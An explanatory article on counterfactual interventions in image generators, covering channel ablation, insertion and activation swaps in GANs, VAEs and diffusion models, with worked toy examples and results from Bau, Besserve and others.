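# Counterfactual interventions on the internal activations of generative image models

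## What does it mean to intervene on a generator's activations?

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, with or without a text prompt, into a picture. It does this through many layers of intermediate values, called activations, which anyone with a copy of the network can overwrite during generation. A counterfactual intervention overwrites some of these activations and compares the resulting picture with the one the same random numbers produce without the change. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it to find out which internal parts of a generator cause which parts of the image.

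Two papers established the basic methods. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu et al., 2018) set groups of activations to zero or to a high value and measured which objects disappeared or appeared. *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models* (Besserve, Mehrjou et al., 2018) transplanted activations from one image into another.

### A generator in two steps

Take a generator G that turns a latent vector z, a random list of numbers, into an image x. Pick any layer and cut the network there. The part before the cut, h, computes the activations r of that layer from z, and the part after it, f, computes the image from r:

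r = h(z), x = f(r), so G(z) = f(h(z)).

The cut changes nothing about the network. It only marks the place where a researcher will reach in.

In a convolutional layer, r is a stack of grids, each produced by sliding a small learned filter across the layer's input. One filter's output is a channel (many papers write "unit"), and the grid of values that a channel takes for one image is its activation map. Places in the grid correspond roughly to places in the picture, so the map shows roughly where in the scene the channel is active. For example, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) studies a generator that starts from 512 random numbers and has 15 convolutional layers. The fourth layer has 512 channels with maps of 8 by 8 values, and the fourteenth has 32 channels with maps of 256 by 256. The last layer outputs the red, green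 and blue values of a 256 by 256 picture.

Since f has only r to work from, r must already contain whatever decides whether the picture will have a tree in it. Bau and colleagues make this point in their 2018 paper in order to set it aside. The presence of the information is a given, and what they want to know is how r encodes it: whether some small group of channels governs the tree while the rest make little difference to it. (Not every generator has so clean a cut. In BigGAN, a large model that Besserve and colleagues also studied, the latent vector feeds into later blocks directly, so f takes z as well as r.)

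### Three ways of making an image

A generative adversarial network (GAN), introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), has two networks during training. The generator G turns a latent vector z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the training set rather than the generator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] and adjusting the generator to lower it, where E is an average over real images in the first term and over latent vectors in the second. With unlimited capacity, training reaches its optimum when generated images follow the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs ½ for every image. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. GANs are convenient to experiment on because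 the generator makes each image in a single pass, so each activation takes one value per image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks, but they are trained toward a shared objective. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) describes a probabilistic encoder, which maps an image to a distribution over short codes, or latent vectors, and a probabilistic decoder, which maps a code to a distribution over images. Training encourages accurate reconstruction, but it also adds noise to the codes and penalises those that stray from a fixed prior distribution. *Advances in Variational Inference* (2017) explains that this leaves the space of codes more evenly filled. To generate a new image, one samples a code from the prior and runs the decoder on it, so the decoder is the generator for the purposes of intervention. The encoder can supply a code for a real photograph,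 and one can then intervene on the reconstruction.

A diffusion model builds its picture gradually. Training takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where the constant ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t grows, until almost nothing but noise remains. The network receives x_t and t and has to predict ε. Generation runs the other way: start from pure noise, let the network estimate the noise, remove some of it, and repeat. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the usual number of steps at 25 to 1000, and cut the cost of each by moving the whole process into a compressed space. An autoencoder shrinks the image to a small grid, the denoising happens on that grid, and a decoder expands the result into pixels. Many recent models use flow matching, a close relative in which,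 as Feng et al. (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, describe it, the network learns the velocity that carries a sample along a straight path from noise to data.

The parts available for intervention have changed with the architecture of the denoising network. Until about 2023, the mainstream choice was the U-Net, according to *oboro* (2025), a paper on training text-to-image models with limited data. A U-Net is a mostly convolutional network whose first half shrinks the grid layer by layer and whose second half enlarges it again, with direct connections between the halves. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) showed that a transformer could replace it. The transformer version cuts the compressed grid into patches and turns each patch into a vector, or token. A 256 by 256 picture, compressed to a 32 by 32 grid and cut into 2 by 2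 patches, becomes 256 tokens. The tokens then pass through a stack of identical layers, and in each layer attention moves information between them. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads. The largest model in the paper has 28 layers with 16 heads in each.

The prompt has to enter somewhere. Rombach and colleagues brought it in through cross-attention layers inside the U-Net. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. At each location of the image, the cross-attention layer computes a query vector from the current activations, and from every prompt vector it computes a key and a value. The output is

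softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

with queries, keys and values stacked in the matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key. In words: the layer compares the location's query with every key, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and returns the average of the values under those weights. A location where a dog is taking shape can in this way draw mostly on the vector for "dog". Some newer transformers have no separate cross-attention. In the MMDiT design, which *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes, text and image tokens have their own parameters but share one joint attention operation.

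For interventions, the main difference between a diffusion model and a GAN is that the diffusion model runs its denoising network repeatedly to generate an image. Each activation takes a new value at every step, so an experimenter must choose which steps to intervene at as well as which component to intervene on.

### Active where the trees are

In a generator of church scenes, a channel's activation map may be high wherever trees appear in the finished picture, across many images. This correlation suggests, but does not establish, that the channel causes the trees to appear. The causal explanation seems more plausible here than it would for an image classifier because the channel becomes active before the picture exists. As Bau and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper, the channel therefore cannot be detecting a tree in the picture.

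A channel may be computed before the image and closely match an object in it without causing that object to appear. All the channels in a layer are computed from the same latent vector, so two can vary together even if one has no effect on the image. Suppose the early layers activate two channels, S and T, wherever a tree will appear, and the later layers build the tree from T but multiply S by weights close to zero. The map of S will match the trees as well as the map of T does, so comparing maps with images can't show which channel produces the trees. S might also affect something that accompanies trees, such as the shade beneath them, rather than the trees themselves. To tell these possibilities apart, we have to change S while leaving T alone.

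Real channels also match objects imperfectly. In a generator of kitchen images, Bau and colleagues found a channel whose peak activation, when thresholded, predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the image will contain a large window. But the generator also made kitchens with large windows while this channel was inactive, and the researchers suggest that other channels could produce windows too. Even in kitchens where the channel is active, we can't tell from the correlation alone how much it contributes to the windows.

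### Same latent vector, one value replaced

"What would this picture have looked like if channel S had been silent?" is a counterfactual question in the sense of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation Besserve and colleagues apply to generators. Pearl describes a system as a set of assignments, each of which computes one variable from others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its assignment with a chosen value and leaving every other assignment unchanged. A neural network's program is already such a set of assignments, whereas for most systems in science the description is a hypothesis that may be wrong.

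Besserve and colleagues' definition carries over directly. Let M be the generator, E a set of internal variables (say, some channels of one layer) and h the values to put there (this h is unrelated to the h used above for the first half of the network). Replacing the assignments for E by h gives a modified generator M_h, and the counterfactual for a latent vector z is the image M_h produces from z. In practice, one runs the generator on z and saves the image, then runs it again on z up to the chosen layer, overwrites the values in E, and computes the remaining layers. The other channels of the chosen layer keep their values because they do not depend on the ones that changed.

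A generator's computation is deterministic once the latent vector z is fixed, so one can run it on the same z with and without the intervention and subtract one image from the other. The whole difference is due to the intervention. In a medical trial, each patient either takes the drug or does not, so nobody can observe the drug's effect on that patient. The trial instead assigns people to two groups at random and compares the averages. Researchers who study generators also average over many latent vectors, but they do so to learn whether an effect seen in one image holds for images in general.

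Many diffusion samplers add fresh random noise at each denoising step. The original and altered runs must then use the same noise throughout, or part of the difference between their images will come from chance. An intervention also affects more of the later computation than it does in a GAN, because the altered output of one step is the input to the next, which carries the change through every remaining step.

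The comparison yields a fact about the network. For example, silencing a channel may remove the trees from an image but leave the church, which is evidence about how the generator composes scenes rather than about real trees and churches.

### Ablation, insertion and swap

The experiments differ mainly in what replaces the original activation. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, an average or some other uninformative value, and the choice of value can change the result. Insertion sets the activation to a high value to make content appear. Bau and colleagues (2018) use both, with zero for ablation and a constant specific to the object class for insertion, and apply them either to a whole activation map or only to chosen positions in it. A swap takes the replacement from another image. Besserve and colleagues draw two latent vectors, record the activations of chosen channels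 while the generator runs on the second, and write those values into the run on the first. They call the procedure hybridisation and the resulting image a hybrid. Researchers who later worked on language models and diffusion models often call it activation patching.

A toy generator has one layer with two channels, A and B, each with a map of a single value, and it produces a two-pixel image. The second step copies A to the left pixel and B to the right pixel. One latent vector gives A = 3 and B = 1, so image 1 is (3, 1). Another gives A = 0 and B = 4, so image 2 is (0, 4).

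| What happens to image 1 | A | B | Resulting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| Ablation of A | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Insertion of A = 5 | 5 | 1 | (5, 1) |
| Swap of B from image 2 | 3 | 4 | (3, 4) |

Observation alone can be misleading even for this generator. Across the two images, A is high when the right pixel is dark and zero when it is bright, which suggests that A affects the right pixel. But ablating A in image 1 leaves the right pixel at 1, so A does not affect it. The same ablation changes nothing in image 2, because A is already zero there.

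The hybrid (3, 4) combines values that occurred separately in these two images but not together. Whether any latent vector would produce that pair depends on the generator's first step. Besserve and colleagues call an intervention "faithful" only if the unmodified generator could also have produced its outputs.

We can see the effect of an intervention on two pixels by eye, but most experiments on full-sized images need an automatic measure. Two are used repeatedly. The first relies on a segmentation network, a separate network that labels each pixel with the kind of thing it shows, so that a program can count tree pixels, for example, before and after an intervention. The second is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones. A lower FID means that the generated set resembles the real set more closely.

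## What happens when channels are switched off or forced on?

In 2018, Bau and colleagues investigated whether a scene generator has internal variables for things like doors and trees, and whether those variables cause the doors and trees to appear. They used Progressive GANs, which learn to make small images first and larger ones as training continues. Each network had learned one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms, from LSUN, a large collection of photographs sorted by scene. In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the main experiments on Progressive GANs with some changes to the procedure. These findings are about GANs, which diffusion models have since largely replaced.

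### Matching channels to objects

The researchers first observe the channels without changing anything. They take one channel's activation map, enlarge it to the size of the picture and mark every pixel where the value exceeds a threshold. A segmentation network, which makes errors of its own, separately marks the pixels that show a given class of object. The agreement between the two masks is their intersection over union, or IoU:

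IoU(u, c) = E|A_u ∩ S_c| / E|A_u ∪ S_c|

Here A_u is the set of pixels where channel u exceeds its threshold, S_c is the set of pixels that show class c, and E is an average over latent vectors. Suppose a channel exceeds its threshold on 300 pixels, trees cover 400, and 200 pixels belong to both sets. The union has 500 pixels, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4. A perfect match would give 1. A channel that is high across the whole picture covers every tree but still has a low IoU, because the union is then the whole picture.

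The score depends on the threshold. In 2018, Bau and colleagues picked a separate threshold for each pair of channel and class, choosing the one that made the channel's mask most informative about the object's mask. They measured this as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy. In 2020, they used the value that a channel exceeds at 1% of positions.

One channel in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter, so the channel responds to more than one pattern of pixels. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables, and in a layer of the living room generator, 65 of 512 channels matched sofas.

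Such matches are most common in the middle of the network. In the living room generator, Bau and colleagues found almost no channels that matched objects in the first convolutional layer, but many in layers 4 to 7. From layer 10 on, channels mostly matched materials, edges and colours. This is why they intervene mainly at layer 4. Even in the middle layers, many channels have no clear match. In the kitchen generator, the layer with the most matches had 67 of 512 channels that reached an IoU of 4% with some object, part, material or colour, according to the 2020 paper.

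### Measuring a causal effect

To test causes, the researchers ablate or insert a set of channels U in one layer, at a set of positions P in their activation maps. With f as the part of the generator after that layer and k as the constants for insertion, the two altered images are

x_a = f(0, rest of the layer), x_i = f(k, rest of the layer).

The average causal effect of the channels U on the class c is then

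δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

where s_c equals 1 where the segmentation network finds the class and 0 elsewhere, and the average runs over latent vectors and positions. Bau and colleagues divide s_c by how often the class occurs in unaltered images, so that they can compare a rare object such as a door with a common one such as a tree.

Suppose trees cover 10% of the tested positions in unaltered images, 30% after insertion and 4% after ablation. The effect is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, or 2.6 after division by 0.10. The unaltered coverage is used only as the divisor, so a set of channels that could add trees but not remove any would still score (0.30 − 0.10)/0.10 = 2. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the generator needs these channels to make its usual trees. That has to be tested by ablation alone. When the researchers report how well they can remove an object, they give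 the share of its pixels that ablation removes.

### Choosing 20 channels out of 512

Objects tend to depend on several channels at once, so Bau and colleagues look for a set of channels with a large joint effect. They fix the set size at 20 so that they can compare results across objects and generators. A layer with 512 channels has about 4 × 10³⁵ such sets, which is far too many to test individually, especially since each test requires many images.

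Testing the channels one at a time would be quick, but it can miss channels that matter jointly. If either of two channels is enough to produce a tree, ablating one leaves the tree in place, so both must be ablated to remove it.

The researchers instead give every channel a weight α_u between 0 and 1 and intervene on all channels partially:

ablation: r becomes (1 − α) · r
insertion: r becomes α · k + (1 − α) · r

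Both formulas apply channel by channel at the positions P. With a weight of 0 a channel keeps its own value. With a weight of 1 it undergoes the full intervention, and with ½ its value falls by half under ablation and moves halfway to k under insertion. Because the weights can vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 of them together instead of trying one set after another. It minimises

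−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂,

where the first term rewards a large causal effect and the second penalises large weights, since the aim is a small set of channels. The constant λ sets the balance between them. After the optimisation, the researchers keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero.

Most randomly sampled positions would be useless for finding the channels for a rare object such as a door, since doors do not occur in sky or grass. Bau and colleagues therefore draw half of the positions for the optimisation from places where the object is present and half from places where it is absent but would appear if all channels took their values from k. The starting weights also matter for rare objects. Bau and colleagues set them to the IoU scores, scaled so that the best-matching channel begins at 1, and the optimisation then corrects this ranking by overlap.

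To test how much this correction helps, Bau and colleagues ablated growing sets of tree channels in the church generator, once in order of optimised weight and once in order of IoU. The optimised order removed more trees. A channel's match with an object is therefore a useful first guess about its effect, but the best-matching channels are not the most effective ones to ablate. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the optimised ranking, because removing trees is part of the optimisation's objective. In 2020, Bau and colleagues returned to the simpler IoU ranking and used it to choose the channels for their removal and insertion figures.

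### Removing objects

In 2020, Bau and colleagues found that ablating the 20 channels of layer 4 with the highest IoU for trees reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 random church images. The images had fewer and smaller trees, but the buildings stayed the same and the images looked about as realistic as before. These channels therefore help produce the trees rather than merely accompany them. Almost half of the tree pixels remained, so other channels must be able to produce trees without these 20.

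The altered picture showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. The researchers conclude that the generator had apparently computed parts of the building that the tree then covered. They take this as strong evidence that it models a scene as more than a flat pattern of visible pixels.

Another explanation fits the same pictures. Layer 4 has a grid of only 8 by 8 positions, and many more layers follow it. Once the tree signal is gone, these later layers may extend the wall from neighbouring positions into the gap. In that case, the unaltered run never contained a wall behind the tree. The finished picture alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, but one could try to do so by checking whether the other 492 channels already encode a wall at the tree's position before the ablation.

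Switching off the channels associated with an object removes some kinds of object more completely than others. In a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues switched off 20 channels for each of five classes of object and measured the loss of pixels over 1,000 images. Most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared, but tables and chairs usually only became smaller and sparser. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as tables and chairs were in conference rooms. In some types of scene, switching off the window channels left smaller or fewer windows, or replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings.

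The researchers suggest, but did not test, that some objects are hard to remove because the generator has learned that the scene requires them. Every conference room in the training photographs has chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows, but curtains in a conference room are optional.

The tables may instead have survived because ablation was limited to 20 channels. If a generator spreads its tables over 60 channels, ablating 20 of them will shrink the tables without removing them, even if tables are optional. This is plausible, since the dining room generator had 31 table channels in one layer and the living room generator had 65 sofa channels. Both explanations could be true, because a network may well use more channels for objects that it has to draw in every picture. Ablating larger sets would help to tell them apart. If tables vanished at 60 channels and the rest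 of the room survived, the number of channels would explain the earlier failure. In *On the Units of GANs*, a short account of the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) write more neutrally that "not every object has a simple causal encoding".

### Inserting doors

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues forced 20 door channels in layer 4 of a church generator to fixed values at a single grid position, which corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels in the picture. They did this on five different buildings, and a door appeared on each, with a size, orientation, material and style that suited the building.

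The inserted values were the same every time, so they cannot have made the doors differ. In this generator, the 20 channels influence whether a door appears at a given place, but the rest of the layer must supply its style and size, which the later layers must combine with the door signal.

The same insertion fails in most places. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tried it at every position of the grid in 10,000 images and counted the new door pixels. Doors were easy to add to buildings, especially on top of an existing window, and nearly impossible to add to trees or sky. Forcing the channels on at an existing door can enlarge it.

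The researchers forced the channels to different values in the two papers. In 2018 they set each channel to its average activation at places where the generator draws a door, as Bau and colleagues also explain in the 2019 account. In 2020 they used each channel's threshold, the value it exceeds at only 1% of positions, which may be higher or lower than its average at doors, depending on the channel. They also chose the 20 channels differently, by causal effect in 2018 and by IoU in 2020. Because of these differences, one can't compare the sizes of the effects across the papers. But doors appeared on buildings and not in the sky under both procedures, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one choice of values.

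Bau and colleagues turned this into a painting program, GANpaint, in which each button ("door", "tree", "dome") controls 20 channels. The user brushes over part of a generated picture, and the program forces the channels on at those positions, or sets them to zero when the user is erasing. If someone paints a dome onto a church with a steeple, a dome replaces the steeple and the network generates the pixels. But a door painted onto the sky typically has no effect.

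#### Where does the door signal go?

The door signal in the sky loses its effect somewhere between layer 4 and the final image. To find out where, Bau and colleagues forced on the 20 door channels at a sample of single positions and compared the activations of every later layer with those of the unaltered run. Because channels differ in typical magnitude, they divided each channel's change by that channel's average magnitude, then averaged the results within each layer.

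The small change at layer 4 grew as it passed through the network and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, close to the finished image, the change was larger if the researchers had inserted the door near a building and smaller if they had inserted it near trees or sky. They also compared the average change at each layer between insertions that visibly altered the picture and those that did not.

This shows that the surroundings affect how strongly the signal propagates, but not by what mechanism. Later layers may detect a door in an impossible place and cancel it. Or they may build a door only when they receive both a door signal and a wall signal, in which case a door fails to appear in the sky because the wall signal is missing, and nothing has to be canceled. The average size of the change is compatible with either explanation and doesn't identify the channels responsible. The researchers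 write that later layers can "veto" a door, which favors the first explanation more than their data justify, but they list how the generator suppresses the signal among the questions they could not answer.

A second intervention could test why the door doesn't appear. If wall channels are also needed, then forcing them on together with the door channels should produce a door in the sky, or at least a piece of wall with a door in it. If some later channels cancel the signal, then switching those channels off should make the door appear.

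### Repairing bad images

Progressive GANs sometimes produce pictures with obvious defects, called artefacts. Bau and colleagues asked whether particular channels cause them. For each of the 512 channels in layer 4, they looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated it most strongly, and noted the channels whose images had conspicuous defects. A person found 20 such channels in about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues then set these 20 channels to zero.

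The FID, for which lower is better, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random channels left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of cases, against 49.9% for the random ablation, about the rate expected from guessing. The random control shows that the gain depends on which channels are ablated. In their 2019 account, Bau and colleagues report the same pattern with different figures for an experiment of the same design. FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and raters preferred the repaired images in 79.0% of cases.

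The researchers computed these FID scores on 10,000 generated images selected for highly active artefact channels, so the images were likely to have the defects. The gain across all of the generator's output may be much smaller.

Bau and colleagues also searched for the channels automatically. For each channel, they generated 200,000 images, took the 10,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that group. Of the 20 channels with the worst scores, 10 were also on the hand-picked list. Ablating the 20 automatically chosen channels brought the FID to 27.6, almost as low as ablating the hand-picked ones did. Ablating all 30 channels on either list brought it to 26.1. The automatic result is slightly circular, because they used FID both to choose the channels and to judge the outcome.

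In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) tested the automatic selection on three Progressive GANs. They labelled generated images by hand to collect 1,000 defective ones per generator. They also developed a method that trains a classifier to recognise defective images, uses it to locate the defects, and then weakens the channels that overlap most with them, working through several layers in turn. Their FID values come from only 1,000 images per group, so they can be compared with one another but not with the 2018 values.

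| FID of the 1,000 images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective images, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random channels ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Channels chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Method of Tousi and colleagues | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, for comparison | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The automatic selection improved the churches and bedrooms but made the faces worse, even slightly worse than random ablation did. Tousi and colleagues ablated a different layer from the 2018 experiment, so this is not an exact replication, but it suggests that the 2018 success depends on the generator and the layer. They also found that a bad FID can point to the wrong channel. The channel with the fifth-worst score in the church generator was most active in quite natural-looking pictures. A group of images may differ from the training set because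 it shows an unusual subject, without being defective.

Choosing how many channels to ablate is also difficult. Several channels can contribute to the same defect, and the 20 with the worst scores did not include all of those behind a recurring fault in the texture of churches. Tousi and colleagues repaired this fault by ablating 15 channels they had picked by hand. But ablating more channels indiscriminately can damage the rest of the image. In one church picture, a stain in the corner shrank as more channels were ablated, while the trees and the building deteriorated. The method of Tousi and colleagues has side effects too, such as removing a person's glasses or turning the face. Human raters classed about half of the corrected images as normal.

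Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) later ablated single values instead of whole channels in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* They counted how often each entry of an activation map is above zero over 30,000 latent vectors, and found that images with many rarely active entries switched on tend to be defective. In three early layers of StyleGAN2, a successor of Progressive GAN, they set to zero every entry that is active in at most 30% of images. On faces, this lowered the FID from 48.9 to 29.6, while random ablation in the same layers raised it to 178.0.

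Rarely active entries also produce unusual features that are not defects. When Choi and colleagues extended the ablation to later layers, most of the background disappeared and the hairstyle changed. Raising the limit from 30% to 50% in the three early layers increased the FID to 38.5, and at 70% the FID reached 277.7. The images with the fewest rarely active entries looked realistic but very similar to each other, so removing defects this way can also make the generator's images less varied.

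## What does swapping activation maps between two images reveal?

Bau and colleagues measured the effects of their ablations and insertions with a segmentation network, so they could only find objects on a list chosen in advance. A generator's channels may be organized in ways that don't match any such list. Besserve and colleagues used no labels when looking for groups of channels that belong together. They swapped activation maps between pairs of images and recorded which pixels changed.

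Other label-free methods at the time focused on the latent vector. They trained generators so that each latent number would control one property of the image, which is called disentanglement. Besserve and colleagues object that the latent numbers are statistically independent, so the properties they control would have to be independent too. Some properties are not, such as skin colour and hair colour in photographs of people. Groups of channels in a hidden layer can vary together across images, and a researcher may still be able to change one group without changing the other.

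### Making a hybrid

A swap copies the activation maps of a set of channels E from one image, the donor, into the forward pass that generates another, the recipient. The two images come from independently drawn latent vectors, z₁ for the recipient and z₂ for the donor. If the channels in E control one aspect of the image and the remaining channels control the others, the resulting hybrid should look like the recipient with that one aspect taken from the donor.

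The donor's values have an advantage over a constant chosen by the researcher because the generator produced them. Besserve and colleagues point out that a very high value can saturate the later parts of the network and cause artefacts. Taking all the maps in E from the same donor also keeps them consistent. If two channels in E each draw half of a nose, the hybrid gets two halves of the same nose. But the donor's maps may still not fit the recipient's other channels, and then the intervention is not faithful.

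### Influence maps

One hybrid shows what changed in one picture. To find out where a set of channels acts in general, Besserve and colleagues make hybrids from many pairs of latent vectors and average the size of the change:

IM(E) = mean over z₁ and z₂ of | hybrid(z₁, z₂) − G(z₁) |

The subtraction works pixel by pixel. Averaging the result over the three colour channels gives a greyscale heat map, the influence map of E. Averaging that map over all pixels gives the individual influence, a single number for the strength of the effect.

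The two-pixel generator from the first section is small enough to do this by hand. It copies channel A to the left pixel and channel B to the right pixel, and its two latent vectors give the images (3, 1) and (0, 4). If both latent vectors are equally likely, four pairs are possible when we swap B:

| Recipient | Donor | Hybrid | Change in left pixel | Change in right pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
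| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 | +3 |
| (0, 4) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | −3 |
| (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |

The absolute changes average 0 for the left pixel and (0 + 3 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.5 for the right, so the influence map of B is (0, 1.5) and its individual influence is 0.75. The same calculation for A gives (1.5, 0). A is high whenever the right pixel is dark, but its influence map is correctly 0 there because A has no effect on that pixel.

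Without the absolute values, the changes of +3 and −3 would cancel and B would seem to have no effect. In this generator the changes always cancel on average, because every pair of latent vectors is as likely as the same pair with donor and recipient exchanged, and the exchange reverses the sign of the change. In a real generator the changes need not cancel exactly, but Besserve and colleagues still take absolute values because a swap may brighten a pixel in one image and darken it in another.

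An influence map also depends on how much a channel varies, because swaps can only find channels that make images differ from each other. If a channel has the same activation map for every latent vector, each swap replaces the map with an identical one, so the influence is zero even if ablating the channel would ruin every picture.

### Grouping channels by where they act

To find sets of channels to swap, Besserve and colleagues first compute an influence map for each individual channel, then group channels with similar maps. In a VAE trained on faces, some channels mainly affected the eyes or mouth, and others the hair or background.

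They first smooth each map by averaging over a small sliding window. Then they set the pixels above the map's 75th percentile to 1 and the rest to 0. Laying out each map as a row gives a matrix S with one row per channel and one column per pixel. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates this matrix as a product,

S ≈ W · H,

in which neither factor has negative entries. H has K rows, each of which is a template, a typical pattern of pixels. W contains the weight of each template in each channel's map. Because the weights cannot be negative, templates can only add to each other and never cancel, and in practice they often correspond to recognisable parts of an image. Each channel joins the group of the template with the largest weight in its map. The researchers choose K by hand.

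Thresholding and clustering discard a lot of information. After thresholding, every channel marks about a quarter of the pixels, however weak or widespread its influence is. A channel that changes the lighting of the whole picture is therefore clustered only by the quarter of the pixels it changes most. A channel that matches two templates almost equally well is still assigned to only one group.

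#### When the grouping is provably right

Besserve and colleagues justify the factorisation with a toy model in which it recovers the true groups. The model has K independent latent numbers Z₁ to Z_K, and each one drives its own group of hidden values:

V_k = φ(a_k · Z_k), Y = M₁V₁ + … + M_K V_K

Here a_k is a list of random coefficients, φ is an increasing function and Y is the image. The matrix M_k has random entries in the rows for a set of pixels I_k and zeros elsewhere, so group k can affect only the pixels in I_k. The sets may overlap, but the key assumption is that each contains at least one pixel that no other group affects.

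Swapping any single hidden value in group k changes exactly the pixels in I_k, so all the values in a group have the same map of pixels with non-zero influence. Besserve and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the factorisation of these maps is unique up to trivial changes such as reordering and identifies the groups.

A two-pixel example shows why each group needs a pixel that no other group affects. If group 1 affects only the left pixel and group 2 affects both, their maps are (1, 0) and (1, 1). Using these maps as the templates fits perfectly and gives each group its own template. But the templates (1, 0) and (0, 1) also fit perfectly, because their sum is group 2's map, and the channels in group 2 then have equal weights for both templates. Adding a third pixel that only group 1 affects changes the maps to (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), which removes the ambiguity.

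Besserve and colleagues give the example of a picture with an object and a background, where the object never reaches the picture's borders and the background never covers its centre. A group for the mouth and a group for the whole face would violate the assumption, because every pixel of the mouth is also part of the face.

Real generators also differ from the toy model in that their channels generally depend on the whole latent vector, their later layers do more than add the groups together, and nobody knows the right K. The practical procedure also sets its threshold at the 75th percentile, while the theorem uses zero. The theorem therefore makes NMF a reasonable choice but doesn't guarantee that the groups it finds in a trained network are correct. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023) later developed the theory of decoders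 that add up separate parts, showed how they can generate reasonable images never seen in training, and confirmed in experiments that additivity was crucial.

### Three generators of faces

Besserve and colleagues first tested the procedure on a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable weight on the penalty for its codes. The model was trained on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. With three groups, the templates corresponded to the background, the face and the hair.

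To test whether this grouping was stable, they split the influence maps at random into three parts and ran the clustering twice, each time on two of the parts, so the runs shared one part. They matched the groups from the two runs and counted how many of the shared channels had the same label. With three groups, agreement was above 90%, compared with roughly a third for random labels. Agreement dropped considerably with four groups. The templates from the two runs were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means identical. NMF gave more stable groups than k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each map to the nearest average map.

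A method can make the same mistake every time, so the hybrids are better evidence than stable grouping that the groups have separate roles. Swapping the face group put the donor's facial features in the recipient's picture and kept the recipient's hair. The hybrids had no visible seams, although nothing in the procedure blends the two images at the boundary. The researchers also made hybrids from real photographs, which they fed into the VAE's encoder. However, they judged the results by eye, and some channels had maps that spread across the regions of several groups.

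The groups were less recognisable in a DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN with a similar architecture, trained on the same photographs. Three groups again gave the most stable templates. One covered the eyes, mouth and top of the head, another the rest of the face, and the third the sides of the picture, including both hair and background. The hybrids still looked good. So swapping a group of channels can work even when the group does not correspond to anything a person would name, and two generators of similar design can divide the same kind of picture differently.

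In BEGAN, a GAN that produces faces at a higher resolution, swapping a group in one layer had little noticeable effect, so Besserve and colleagues swapped channels from the same group in two successive layers, 5 and 6. Swapping one group transferred the hair, another the eye contours, mouth and nose, and a third the eyelids and face shape. Hair and background may have shared a group because the tighter framing of these pictures left little room for them. The FID of the hybrids stayed close to that of ordinary generated images.

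Besserve and colleagues think BEGAN needed the double swap because it has more layers. The double swap also makes the hybrid harder to interpret. In a plain stack of layers, overwriting the group in layer 6 erases whatever the swap in layer 5 did to that group. The swap in layer 5 can then affect the image only through the other channels of layer 6, which compute their values from a mixture of donor and recipient and so no longer match the recipient's. If the double swap works better than a swap in layer 6 alone, some of the information about the hair or mouth probably passes through channels outside the group.

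### Koalas and teddy bears

BigGAN generates pictures of many kinds of object from a latent vector and a class label, such as "koala". Besserve and colleagues used a version with 12 blocks of four convolutional layers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They again divided the channels into three groups, this time to make hybrids between classes, and found that swapping two successive layers within a block worked better than swapping one.

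In some hybrids of a rooster and an ostrich, the bird stayed almost the same while the background changed. A swap in the fifth block instead produced a bird whose shape mixed the two. One hybrid of a koala and a teddy bear showed a teddy bear in a tree. Another showed an animal with a teddy bear's texture and a koala's colour on a plain indoor background.

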